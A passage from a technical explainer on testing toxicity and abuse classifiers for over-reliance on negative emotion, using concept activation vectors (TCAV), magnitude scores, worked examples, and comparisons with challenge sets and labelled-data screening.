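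The test is a version of TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors".

### From zebras to abusive tweets

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV for image classifiers. To test whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, researchers collect pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and save the classifier's representation of each. Each representation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space. A linear classifier learns a flat boundary between the striped points and the random ones. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side. If moving the representations of zebra pictures in this direction usually raises the "zebra" logit, stripes count as evidence for "zebra" in this model.

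Kim's team checked TCAV on networks whose reliance on a concept they could also measure another way. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the dataset with different proportions of wrong captions. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to see how much it relied on the captions. The TCAV scores closely matched these results, including for cucumbers, where some networks relied on the caption and others on the picture.

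In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) applied the method to abuse detection. They asked whether classifiers trained on data from before COVID-19 would recognise the anti-Asian abuse that came with the pandemic. In two such classifiers, moving a tweet's representation towards explicit anti-Asian abuse raised the abuse logit for 96% and 92% of ordinary tweets. For implicit abuse, such as "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus", the figures ranged from 0% to 32%. The classifiers also performed worse on implicit abuse, with F1 scores of 0.69 and 0.65 on a collection of mostly explicit abuse but 0.27 and 0.29 on a mostly implicit one. The team had to choose 100 tweets by hand to define each kind of abuse, a step that later studies avoided by using templates.

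### The procedure

1. Put each word on the list into a short template, such as "They are [emotion word]." These sentences are the concept examples. Collect a set of random texts as well.
2. Run the classifier on all of them and save its representation of each.
3. Draw a random sub-sample of the concept examples and another of the random texts. Train a linear classifier to separate their representations, and take the direction at right angles to its boundary as a CAV. Repeat this with new sub-samples to get many CAVs.
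4. Take a separate pool of ordinary texts. For each text and each CAV, calculate how fast the abuse logit rises as the text's representation moves along the CAV.
5. For each CAV, summarise the results in a direction score and a magnitude score.
6. Do the same for a "random concept", using random texts in place of the concept examples, and compare its scores with the real concept's in a t-test.

For their 2023 tests, Nejadgholi and colleagues collected 1,000 random examples and trained the linear classifier for each CAV on 50 concept examples and 200 random ones. The pool in step 4 contained 2,000 tweets, found by searching for very common words so that the topics would vary. Kim's team had used only pictures of the class being tested, such as zebras. For abuse, it is more useful to test whether the concept pushes an ordinary text towards the abusive label. In any case, the anti-Asian abuse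 study found that the choice of texts made little difference.

Step 3 alone can't show that a concept affects the output. In *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) study programs that grade learners' spoken English. A linear classifier may be able to predict a speaker's first language from the grader's representation even if the language has no effect on the grade, so they look for bias only where a concept is both recoverable from the representation and aligned with the direction that raises the grade. If the linear classifier does no better than chance, the CAV is meaningless and the later steps are pointless.

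### The formulas

Let r be the representation of a text x, h(r) the abuse logit, and v the CAV. The sensitivity of the logit to the concept at x is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(r) · v.

The gradient, ∇h(r), lists how fast the logit rises with each number in r. Standard software can compute it, because training uses gradients too. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. S(x) is positive if a tiny step towards the concept raises the logit. For a pool of n texts,

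direction score = (number of texts with S(x) > 0) / n,

magnitude score = (sum of all positive S(x)) / n.

Kim's team used the direction score and noted that another measure could take the size of the derivatives into account. Nejadgholi's team introduced such a measure, the magnitude score, in 2023. The direction score can't be used to distinguish a concept that outweighs everything else in the text, which is a sign of over-reliance, from one that barely raises the logit of every text, because both have a score of 1.

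Some classifiers compute one logit for "abusive" and another for "not abusive", and the score depends on the difference between them. A step towards the concept can then raise the "abusive" logit but lower the score, if the "not abusive" logit rises more. Using the difference between the logits as h avoids this problem. According to the documentation of PyTorch Concepts, a software library, the official TCAV code uses the gradient of the training loss instead of the logit's. This takes both logits into account, but it gives very little weight to texts that the classifier already scores close to 1, so its magnitudes aren't comparable with those from the logit's gradient.

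### A two-dimensional example

Real representations contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a linear classifier separates concept examples from random texts along the line 3x + 4y = 10. The direction perpendicular to this line is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives a CAV of length 1, v = (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose also that two abuse classifiers, A and B, happen to have this same CAV. The table gives invented gradients for four ordinary texts.

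| Text | Gradient in A | S(x) in A | Gradient in B | S(x) in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| 2 | (2, −0.5) | 0.8 | (−1, 1) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0, 1.5) | 1.2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 |
| 4 | (3, −1) | 1.0 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 |

For text 1 in A, S(x) = 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0. Every derivative is positive, so both classifiers have a direction score of 1. The magnitude score is 4.0 / 4 = 1.0 for A and 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 for B. B's logit responds mostly to changes in the representation along other directions.

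Suppose that text 1 has a logit of −3 in both classifiers, a score of 0.05. If the derivatives stayed the same over a longer distance, moving four units along the CAV would raise the logit to 1 in A and to −2.2 in B. The scores would be 0.73 and 0.10, so at a threshold of 0.5 the move would cause A, but not B, to flag the text. In a real network, the derivatives change along the way, and the magnitude score describes only the first tiny step.

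A fifth text with a derivative of −0.5 would lower A's direction score to 0.8. A's magnitude score would also be 0.8, because the positive derivatives would still sum to 4.0 but n would be 5. A derivative of −50 would give the same scores, because neither score depends on how far the logit falls.

### Making magnitudes comparable

The magnitude score depends on the length of the CAV. If the CAV were (3, 4) instead of (0.6, 0.8), B's magnitude score would be 1.0, the same as A's. A linear classifier's training partly determines the length of the direction it learns, so Kim's team define the CAV to have length 1.

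Even then, one model's representations may contain much larger numbers than another's, so a step of length 1 changes them relatively less. Labroo and colleagues therefore multiply the unit CAV by the average length of the model's representations. If that average were 2 for A and 10 for B, the rescaled magnitude scores would both be 2.0, and the fivefold difference would disappear. Anyone who compares magnitudes across models should also report these average lengths.

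Software can also use the same name for a different quantity. Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability*, the documentation of a ready-made TCAV tool, defines "magnitude" as the sum of the positive derivatives divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the derivatives. If every derivative is positive, this ratio is 1, however small the derivatives are. A and B would both get 1, so the tool would not show the difference that the 2023 magnitude score is meant to show.

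### Comparing with random concepts

Any set of texts produces a CAV, even if the texts have nothing in common. Kim's team therefore trained CAVs repeatedly, typically 500 times, against different random pictures. They accepted a concept only if a t-test showed that its average direction score differed from 0.5, the value they expected for a concept with no consistent effect. The magnitude score has no such neutral value, so Nejadgholi's team compared both scores with those of random concepts. This comparison is safer for the direction score too, because random concepts averaged 0.7 rather than 0.5 in two of their three classifiers.

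In a t-test on hundreds of CAVs, the size of the difference matters more than the p-value. The CAVs are not fully independent, because their sub-samples come from the same few hundred sentences, and with enough CAVs even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how the choice of random examples affects the results, including in a BERT sentiment classifier and a small language model. Doubling the number of random examples roughly halves the variance of the CAV, but the direction score often doesn't become steadier in the same way. If a text's derivative is close to zero, a tiny change in the CAV can reverse the derivative's sign, which changes how the text is counted. To get stable scores, they recommend training many CAVs, each on a modest number of random examples, and averaging the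 scores. The magnitude score should be less affected by these sign changes, because a derivative close to zero adds almost nothing to the sum whatever its sign.

Both of the 2022 studies by Nejadgholi's team avoided the linear classifier. In the anti-Asian abuse study, they found that trained CAVs depended so much on the choice of random texts that the results were not reproducible. Instead, they averaged the representations of a few concept examples and used the average as the CAV. This changes the baseline to about 0, the direction score that random tweets got in these studies, so a score of 0 means "no different from random tweets". Random tweets probably scored so low because an average of representations mostly reflects what all texts have in common, and moving towards that lowers the abuse logit. For a stable CAV, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend subtracting the average representation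 of the random texts from that of the concept examples.

Random tweets also differ from template sentences such as "They are disgusting" in length and structure, so a CAV may partly capture the template. One precaution is to put neutral words into the same template and check that their scores stay low. Another is to use what Kim's team call a relative CAV, which separates two concepts from each other, here emotional and neutral words in otherwise identical sentences. The template would then have no influence on the boundary.

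### What the sentiment study found

*Towards Procedural Fairness*, the other 2022 study by Nejadgholi and colleagues, tested the classifier called Civil in the previous section, which scores a text for toxicity and several subtypes. They chose 500 common adjectives that can describe people, 100 at each of five levels from very negative to very positive, and put each into the template "They are [word]." For each level they computed 100 CAVs, each the average of 50 sentences, and used 1,000 random tweets as the pool. They also added two control concepts, one made of profane words in the same template, which they expected to get high scores for some labels, and one made of random tweets, which they expected to get low scores for all of them.

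The table gives the average direction scores.

| Label | Very negative | Negative | Neutral to very positive | Profane words | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Insult | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Obscene | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Sexual Explicit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Identity Attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Threat | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

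Both controls behaved as expected, and the zeros for neutral and positive words show that the template itself did not cause the high scores. The differences between labels also make sense, because an insult usually contains a negative word, whereas a threat must express an intention to harm and an identity attack must target a group. "They are terrible" does neither.

The team then checked the scores by adding the template sentences to random tweets and recording how much the classifier's scores changed. Very negative sentences raised the toxicity score by 0.22 on average and negative ones by 0.12. Neutral and positive ones changed it by 0.01 or less.

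The two methods disagreed about a deliberately incoherent concept that mixed very negative with very positive words. Adding its sentences to tweets raised the toxicity score by 0.11, almost as much as the negative words did, but its direction score was only 0.01, compared with 0.47 for the negative words. A rise of 0.11 is about what one would expect if half the sentences raised the score by 0.22 and the other half had no effect. The CAV averaged both kinds of sentence, so it no longer pointed towards negative sentiment. Nejadgholi's team see this as an advantage of TCAV, because it distinguishes concepts that the classifier has learned as a single feature from arbitrary mixtures. But it also means that if a word list mixes words with opposite effects, TCAV can miss an influence that is clear from the toxicity scores.

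### When the subject is a named group

In the second half of the study, the team replaced "They" with each of HateCheck's seven groups. They also used "These people" and "These things" as baselines. For "These things", almost every direction score was 0. The next table gives the Toxicity direction scores for most of the other subjects.

| Subject | Very negative | Neutral | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|
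| These people | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Trans people | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

With "These people", only negative words raised the toxicity logit. With most of the named groups, neutral words raised it too, and for gay people, Black people and Muslims, even very positive words often did. The pattern was stronger for Identity Attack, where very positive words scored 0.99 for gay people and Black people and 0.97 for Muslims. Sexual Explicit scores were between 0.73 and 0.88 for gay people at every level of sentiment, but 0 for almost all the other subjects. For Threat, very negative words scored 0.33 with Muslims and close to 0 with most others. With "Disabled people", the classifier instead lost its sensitivity to negative words under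 both Toxicity and Insult.

These results are surprising because Unitary had trained this model not to treat neutral mentions of a group as toxic. Nejadgholi's team conclude that a sentence such as "Black people are wonderful" makes a toxic label more likely. However, the study reports only direction scores for the named groups, and these don't measure the size of the increase. A score of 0.92 means that the logit rises for 92% of tweets, but the rise may be too small to change any decision.

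The results also affect the design of tests for negative emotion, because a CAV built from the 2023 study's "[group] are [emotion word]" sentences can combine the emotion's influence with the group name's. Scores for "[group] are [neutral word]" would show how much the group name contributes. For the four separate emotions, the team avoided this problem by using "They are [emotion word]".

### Why labels are unnecessary, and where the method can't be used

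The sentence "They are terrible" has no clear label without context, so it can't be used in a challenge set. It can still help define a concept for TCAV, because the calculation uses only the change in the logit, not a correct label. The pool of ordinary texts needs no labels either. This is why a word list and a template can replace weeks of writing and annotation, and why Nejadgholi's team prefer the method when no challenge set exists.

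Both scores are useful only for comparing classifiers, not as error rates. Negative emotion is evidence of abuse, so the logit *should* rise when a text moves towards it, and a good classifier may well have a direction score of 1. The magnitude score comes closer to measuring over-reliance, but no particular value marks the point at which a concept has too much influence.

The test also doesn't cover a writer's own anger, because its template is "They are [emotion word]." CAVs may not carry over to other kinds of text, either. In *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*, Schröder, Schulz and Hammer (2025) found that CAVs derived from biographies identified gender in biographies with an F1 score of 0.91, but CAVs derived from other datasets scored only 0.45.

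TCAV's strictest requirement is access to the model's representations and gradients. It therefore can't be applied to Perspective or to a language model that is available only through an API, an interface that takes in a text and returns a score or a reply. It also doesn't work on a keyword filter, which has no gradients. It can be used on models with downloadable weights, and a company can run it on its own classifier. Nejadgholi's team advise giving only trusted parties access to a model's inner layers, because others could use that access to write toxic texts that the classifier misses. An outsider who can only obtain scores can still add "They are terrible." to a few hundred ordinary comments and measure how much each score rises.

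## Whether the internal metrics agree with the challenge set

Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the two TCAV scores lead to the same judgement of the three classifiers as the challenge sets, without writing and labelling test texts. Their published scores support this for the worst classifier, TweetEval, but give little reason to trust TCAV for finer comparisons, such as between Civil and Jigsaw.

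### The direction scores

The table gives the share of ordinary tweets whose abuse logit rises with a small step towards each concept, averaged over many CAVs.

| Concept | Civil | Jigsaw | TweetEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion about protected groups | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disgust | 0.48 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Anger | 0.26 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Sadness | 0.31 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Fear | 0.19 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
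| Random concepts | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

These scores barely separate Jigsaw from TweetEval, although Jigsaw did better on every part of both challenge sets.

Civil's scores for the four emotions are all below its average for random concepts. Nejadgholi's team infer that Civil has not fully learned negative emotion as a single coherent feature. This is surprising because in their 2022 sentiment study, the same classifier had a direction score of 0.87 for very negative adjectives in the same "They are [word]" template. The two studies used different word lists, and in the earlier one the team averaged the concept examples instead of training a linear classifier. Either difference could explain the discrepancy. The baseline also rose from 0 for random tweets in 2022 to 0.5 for random concepts in 2023, so a score of 0.47 for moderately negative words was a clear effect in the first study, but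 0.48 for disgust counted as no effect in the second.

### Magnitude beside false sufficiency

The next table gives the magnitude scores, which also reflect how steeply the logit rises. The false sufficiency score from the matching challenge set is in brackets. A higher score is meant to be worse on both measures.

| Concept | Civil | Jigsaw | TweetEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion about protected groups | 0.05 (0.41) | 0.04 (0.40) | 0.15 (0.50) |
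| Disgust | 0.05 (0.13) | 0.08 (0.08) | 0.20 (0.36) |
| Anger | 0.02 (0.35) | 0.05 (0.28) | 0.17 (0.36) |
| Sadness | 0.02 (0.19) | 0.03 (0.14) | 0.11 (0.35) |
| Fear | 0.01 (0.25) | 0.05 (0.22) | 0.13 (0.35) |
| Random concepts | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The study doesn't compare the two measures cell by cell, but the published figures allow it. The TweetEval classifier does worst on both measures for all five concepts, and its magnitudes are at least 2.5 times those of either other classifier. Nejadgholi and colleagues emphasise this agreement.

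The agreement between the internal metrics and the challenge set is weaker evidence than it looks, because with three classifiers, two unrelated measures would pick the same one as worst a third of the time. The results for the five concepts aren't independent, since they involve the same models and overlapping word lists. If TweetEval has high magnitudes for some general reason, it will have them for every concept.

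On all four emotions, Jigsaw has a higher magnitude than Civil but a lower false sufficiency score, so a developer choosing between the two would pick Civil by magnitude and Jigsaw by false sufficiency. The disagreement is clearest for anger, where Civil did almost as badly as TweetEval on the challenge set (0.35 against 0.36) but had a much lower magnitude (0.02 against 0.17).

But neither measure firmly separates Civil from Jigsaw. One badly handled template could account for Jigsaw's lead on any single emotion in the challenge set. Civil's magnitudes also vary so much between CAVs that their standard deviations (0.03 to 0.06) are larger than their averages.

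The comparison also depends on the baseline, since random concepts had an average magnitude of 0.05 in Jigsaw and 0.00 in Civil. After subtracting these values, Civil has the higher magnitude on all four emotions, so the two measures agree. Nejadgholi's team read the scores in a similar way, comparing each concept with random ones and finding that Jigsaw's magnitudes are not significantly high. But the correction is very uncertain, because the standard deviation of Jigsaw's random magnitudes is also 0.05, as large as their average. It also doesn't settle the comparison on the protected-group concept, where Civil's magnitude was significantly above the random level and Jigsaw's was not, but their false sufficiency scores were almost the same, at 0.41 and 0.40.

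Subtracting a baseline can't correct the order of the emotions within a classifier, which is also wrong. Disgust has the highest magnitude in all three classifiers, but in Civil and Jigsaw it has the lowest false sufficiency score. In TweetEval, the magnitude for disgust is nearly twice that for sadness, while the false sufficiency scores differ by only 0.01. The correlation between the two measures is 0.54 across the 12 combinations of classifier and emotion, but −0.57 without TweetEval. The figures are few and related, so they can't establish a negative relationship, but they show no positive one when TweetEval is excluded.

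The paper's closing summary goes beyond ranking the classifiers and says that the best-performing ones "did not over-rely on this concept", because their magnitudes were low. But on the HateCheck set, Civil and Jigsaw labelled most of the harmless denunciations as abusive over a wide range of thresholds. Whatever the cause, a developer who looked only at magnitudes would have had no warning of these errors.

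### Why the two measures can disagree

The magnitude score describes the effect of adding a little of the concept to an ordinary text, while false global sufficiency concerns whether context can override the concept once it is present. An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Let c be the amount of negative emotion in a text, from 0 to 1, and let d be 1 if the text objects to an insult and 0 otherwise. The insult has c = 1 and d = 0, and the denunciation has c = 1 and d = 1. Three classifiers, K, L and M, compute their logits as follows.

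| Classifier | Logit | Derivative on ordinary text | Score for insult | Score for denunciation | False sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | −4 + 6c − 8cd | 6 | 0.88 | 0.002 | 0.06 |
| L | −4 + 6c | 6 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| M | −4 + 2c | 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

K and L have the same magnitude score because ordinary tweets rarely object to insults, so d is almost always 0. But K classifies the denunciation correctly, while L treats negative emotion as sufficient for abuse. M has the lowest magnitude score and misses the insult. An advantage of the magnitude score is that it distinguishes L from M, which the false sufficiency score does not.

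An evaluator could distinguish K from L by running TCAV on a pool of denunciations and accounts of discrimination instead. On texts that object to an insult, K's derivative is 6 − 8 = −2, while L's is still 6. Collecting those texts takes much of the effort that TCAV was supposed to save, though the evaluator needs only the harmless half of a challenge set.

A second cause is the scale of the logits. Suppose a classifier gives abusive texts a logit of 2 and harmless ones a logit of −2. Its scores are 0.88 and 0.12, and its false sufficiency score is 0.12. Doubling every logit doesn't change any decisions at a threshold of 0.5, but it doubles the magnitude score and lowers the false sufficiency score to 0.02. So a more confident classifier can look worse by one measure and better by the other. This could explain the raw scores of Civil and Jigsaw, although nobody has checked. The 2023 formula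 doesn't adjust for the spread of a classifier's logits or the length of its representations. Dividing each magnitude by the standard deviation of the logits on the same tweets would be a simple first correction.

The challenge set may also be the measure that is wrong. In the second set's printed examples, the emotion words give away the label, so a classifier that reacts strongly to disparaging words could get a low false sufficiency score for disgust. The same reaction raises its magnitude for disgust, because the CAV's word list contains many disparaging words. This reaction could therefore give disgust both the highest magnitude and the lowest false sufficiency score, and the magnitude would be the more accurate measure. Only a challenge set that uses every word under both labels could settle this.

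### Whether TCAV can find a known fault

The 2023 comparison has no independent record of how much each classifier relies on negative emotion. Other researchers have avoided this problem by training models to have a particular fault and checking whether an explanation method reveals it. Their experiments use images, so the results may not carry over fully to text.

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To confirm that a model had learned to rely on the signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as faulty if more than 85% of those images switched to the class with the signal,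 and as normal if, for every signal, fewer than 10% switched.

When the researchers tested for the right signal, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but did not reliably detect reliance on the blur. When they pretended not to know the signal and tested only ordinary medical concepts, the scores of faulty and normal models did not differ significantly. TCAV rarely flagged normal models by mistake, whereas heatmaps of important pixels often highlighted a signal that the model didn't use.

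Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. For a faulty model, the median answer was 4 among people who saw only its predictions, 3 among those who saw TCAV scores, and 2 among those who saw TCAV scores and knew there might be misleading signals. Of three explanation methods, only TCAV led informed participants to reject the faulty model.

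Someone testing for negative emotion already knows which concept to look for, so the more encouraging results apply. In these experiments, TCAV did well at detecting that a classifier relies on a known concept. Any reliance on a hospital tag is a fault, because the tag has no bearing on a diagnosis. But an abuse classifier *should* rely on negative emotion to some extent, so detecting that reliance doesn't show whether it is excessive.

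Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, partly answer the pessimistic result about unknown signals. They trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models for each of three signals, on two sets of simple computer-generated images. They then trained a program to tell whether an explanation came from a faulty model, and tested it on explanations from models it had not seen. With concept-based explanations, the program was right 57% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Concept-based explanations were the least informative of the three kinds in five of the six tests, while with heatmaps the program was right 100% of the time in one test.

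So explanations can contain evidence of a fault that people overlook. This isn't a reason to use TCAV here, because Cardozo and colleagues tested a different concept method, Concept Model Extraction. Their detector also needs dozens of models whose faults are already known, which somebody choosing among three downloaded classifiers won't have.

### When a CAV represents something else

A CAV is named after the concept its training examples represent, but the linear classifier may have separated those examples by some other feature. The usual safeguard is to check that the classifier detects the concept in new examples. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) shows that this check can fail badly.

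They took 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, and trained a linear classifier to recognise each one from an image model's representations. Next they collected images that the classifier had wrongly accepted as containing the object. For horses, these might be empty pastures. They then trained a second linear classifier to separate these false positives from other images without the object. None of the second classifiers was trained on images labelled as containing its object, yet they recognised their objects with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the original classifiers.

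The two CAVs for each object also pointed in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.62. For sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms, it was only 0.44. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, the standard method's accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, barely better than guessing. Subtracting one average representation from another makes a CAV more stable, but accuracy still fell from 80% to 54%, so a stable CAV can be consistently wrong.

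A CAV for negative emotion could similarly capture the template instead of the emotion. Perfect accuracy on the training examples would not rule this out. The 2023 study trained each CAV on 250 texts, and even the smaller version of RoBERTa represents a text with 768 numbers, which is normally enough to separate any 250 texts however someone labels them. Testing the linear classifier on emotion words in varied sentences and on neutral words in the template would be the equivalent of changing the background.

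A CAV that tracks the right concept may also track others. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) calls this entanglement and demonstrates it with computer-generated images of coloured shapes. In one version of the dataset, only triangles could be red. A model trained to recognise striped triangles of any colour found all 2,374 of them in the test images, so it probably didn't depend on red. But red still got a high TCAV score, because the CAV for red was similar to the CAV for triangles. Negative emotion is likely to be similarly entangled with insults and profanity, because they often occur together. A high score for disgust might then reflect the classifier's justified response to insults.

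The choice of layer can also change the answer. A neural network computes a new representation at each layer, and TCAV can use any of them. Nicolson and colleagues measured how often layers agreed on whether a concept's score was above or below that of random concepts, on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (full agreement). The average was 0.84 for the coloured shapes and 0.87 for a standard photo classifier. Layers disagreed seriously (0.5 or less) for 23% and 14% of the combinations of concept and class, respectively. In a skin cancer model, the scores at one layer suggested that a ruler in the picture made a melanoma diagnosis more likely, while those at another suggested the opposite, although the CAVs were almost equally accurate at both layers. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues likewise found several late layers in which the concept "dog" had no clear effect on the dog classes. The 2023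 scores for abuse classifiers come from one representation per text, so they don't show whether other layers would agree.

A CAV can also encode a concept's position. Nicolson's team made separate CAVs for stripes on the left and on the right of an image. For a class that required striped triangles on the left, the left-hand CAV had a high score, while the right-hand CAV's score often didn't differ from the random level. In the template "They are [emotion word]", the emotion word always comes last in a very short sentence. It is an open question whether the resulting CAV also represents an emotion word in the middle of a long complaint. An evaluator can test this by varying the templates.

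*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares ways of repairing image classifiers that rely on a misleading feature. Some of these methods use a CAV to find the feature, then remove it from the representation or penalise the model for responding to it. Delzer and Bender explain that the examples used to compute the CAV, with and without the feature, should normally come from the same class, because otherwise the CAV points partly towards the feature and partly towards the class.

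A CAV for negative emotion may partly represent abuse itself, because sentences such as "They are disgusting" tend to get high abuse scores and the random tweets they are compared with tend to get low ones. Moving towards the CAV will then raise the abuse logit regardless of how much the classifier relies on emotion. An evaluator could avoid this by comparing emotional and neutral sentences that are all harmless, such as "Teachers were infuriated by the injustice" and "Teachers were informed of the decision". But somebody has to check that the sentences are harmless, so the method no longer works without labels.

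The repairs support CAVs only indirectly. Explanation-based methods generally did better than the alternatives, but the most consistent one, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, adds edited images to the training data and doesn't need a CAV. Delzer and Bender also found it hard to choose between repaired models when the validation data contained very few examples that broke the misleading pattern. In most of their datasets, the rarest group had only two examples. Harmless texts with negative emotion can be just as scarce in ordinary validation data, which is another reason to write some for the challenge set.

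### Concept gradients

Using a CAV means assuming that one direction represents the concept in every text. Nejadgholi and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of their study and suggest that future work drop it. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that drops it by replacing the linear classifier with any trainable model that recognises the concept, such as a second neural network.

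Let g(x) be the output of this concept model for a text's representation x, and f(x) the output of the abuse classifier. The smallest step in x that raises g by a tiny amount δ is δ∇g / ‖∇g‖², where ‖∇g‖ is the length of the gradient. That step changes f by δ(∇g · ∇f) / ‖∇g‖². Dividing by δ gives the concept gradient,

CG(x) = (∇g · ∇f) / ‖∇g‖².

CG(x) measures how much the classifier's output changes per unit of change in the concept. If g is linear, ∇g is the same for every text and points along the CAV. If the CAV also has length 1, CG(x) equals the derivative that TCAV uses. If g is not linear, the direction of ∇g can differ from text to text, which seems reasonable for a concept like anger, which people express in many different ways.

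Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection*, applied the method to a RoBERTa classifier they had trained on 36,000 comments from the Civil Comments data. Their concepts were the dataset's subtypes of toxicity, including insult, threat and identity attack. A neural concept model recognised these with an average accuracy of 89.6%, compared with 81.8% for a linear one. They take this as evidence that a single direction can't capture some concepts. It may be, but a model with more parameters will often be more accurate anyway, and *Probing the Probes* shows that accuracy reveals little about what a concept model has learned. The neural model was also much weaker on some concepts than the average suggests, with F1 scores of 0.61 for both threats and identity attacks.

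Garg and colleagues summarise a concept's influence by averaging the absolute values of the concept gradients. This includes the negative values that the magnitude score discards, but it treats a concept that lowers the toxicity score like one that raises it. They also have a language model pick out the words that seem to have caused misclassifications and sort them into groups. For each group, they average the absolute concept gradients over the texts that contain any of its words. A high average is supposed to show that the words cause errors by making the classifier give a concept too much weight. However, the average also includes correctly classified texts, so it measures how sensitive the classifier is to the concept in texts with those words, without separating justified from excessive influence.

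As a follow-up, Garg and colleagues propose adding machine-written toxic sentences that avoid the listed words to the training data, then checking whether the classifier still gives the concepts too much weight. These sentences would teach the classifier that the words are not *necessary* for toxicity. To teach it that the words are not sufficient, the training data would need harmless sentences that contain them. Garg and colleagues rule these out because they hold that explicitly toxic words inherently contribute to toxicity, but HateCheck's denunciations repeat words such as "disgusting" and are harmless.

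Concept gradients remove one of TCAV's assumptions but keep its main limitation. They are still derivatives, so they measure the effect of a small change to a text, not whether the surrounding words can reverse the classifier's decision.

### When to use the internal metric

The magnitude score can help an evaluator decide what to test first, and is worth computing when they have the weights of several classifiers, no challenge set, and too many candidate concepts to write test texts for all of them. It is most informative for versions of one classifier that share an architecture and training method, because their logits and representations are more likely to have similar scales. A classifier that stands out as clearly as TweetEval did should be tested early. Evaluators should not base decisions on small differences in magnitude or clear a classifier because its magnitude is low.

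Before acting on a high magnitude, the evaluator should check that

- the linear classifier behind the CAV recognises the concept in new sentences with different wording;
- neutral words in the same template give a much lower magnitude;
- the result holds in several layers and with several sets of random texts;
- the classifier still stands out after correction for the scale of its logits and representations.

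These checks are evidence that the CAV represents the concept and that the classifier responds to it unusually strongly, but they can't show that the classifier ignores context. To test that, the evaluator needs matched pairs in which the same emotion word appears in an abusive and a harmless sentence. Twenty pairs with different wording would be a reasonable start, and the test requires no access to the model's internals. If the classifier gives both sentences high scores in most pairs, that confirms the suspicion that it over-relies on the concept. If it separates them well at the thresholds people will use, the high magnitude is no reason to reject it.

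## Testing with edited texts and existing labelled data

An evaluator with no challenge set and no access to the classifier's internals can still observe its outputs on existing labelled data or on edited versions of ordinary texts. Language models can now write these edited versions cheaply.

### Screening labelled data

The simplest check is to compare how often the classifier flags harmless texts that contain the concept with how often it flags harmless texts that don't. Over-reliance makes the first rate higher. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), an automated method for finding and testing shortcuts in text classifiers, uses a comparison of this kind before moving on to edits.

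Suppose a test set contains 2,000 harmless comments, of which 100 express negative emotion about a group. A classifier flags 23 of those 100 (23%) and 140 of the other 1,900 (7.4%). A two-proportion test shows whether chance could explain the gap:

z = (p₁ − p₀) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)).

Here p₁ and p₀ are the two rates, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of comments, and p is the rate across all 2,000 comments, 8.15%. This gives z = 0.156 / 0.028 = 5.6. Ravuru and Srivastava require a one-sided p-value below 0.01, which corresponds to z > 2.33, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

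Both groups have to contain only harmless comments. If the comparison group included abusive comments, correct detections would raise its flag rate and hide the over-reliance. It is also safer to use held-out comments, because the classifier may have memorised the exceptions in its training data, which UNMASK uses for screening.

The method needs enough harmless texts with the concept, and somebody has to identify them. The earlier example of 1,000 held-out comments had only five, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

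A raised rate can also come from something that accompanies the concept. The next table splits the same 2,000 comments by whether they contain a swear word.

| Harmless comments | Flagged, with negative emotion | Flagged, without it |
|---|---|---|
| With a swear word | 20 of 40 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Without a swear word | 3 of 60 (5%) | 90 of 1,800 (5%) |
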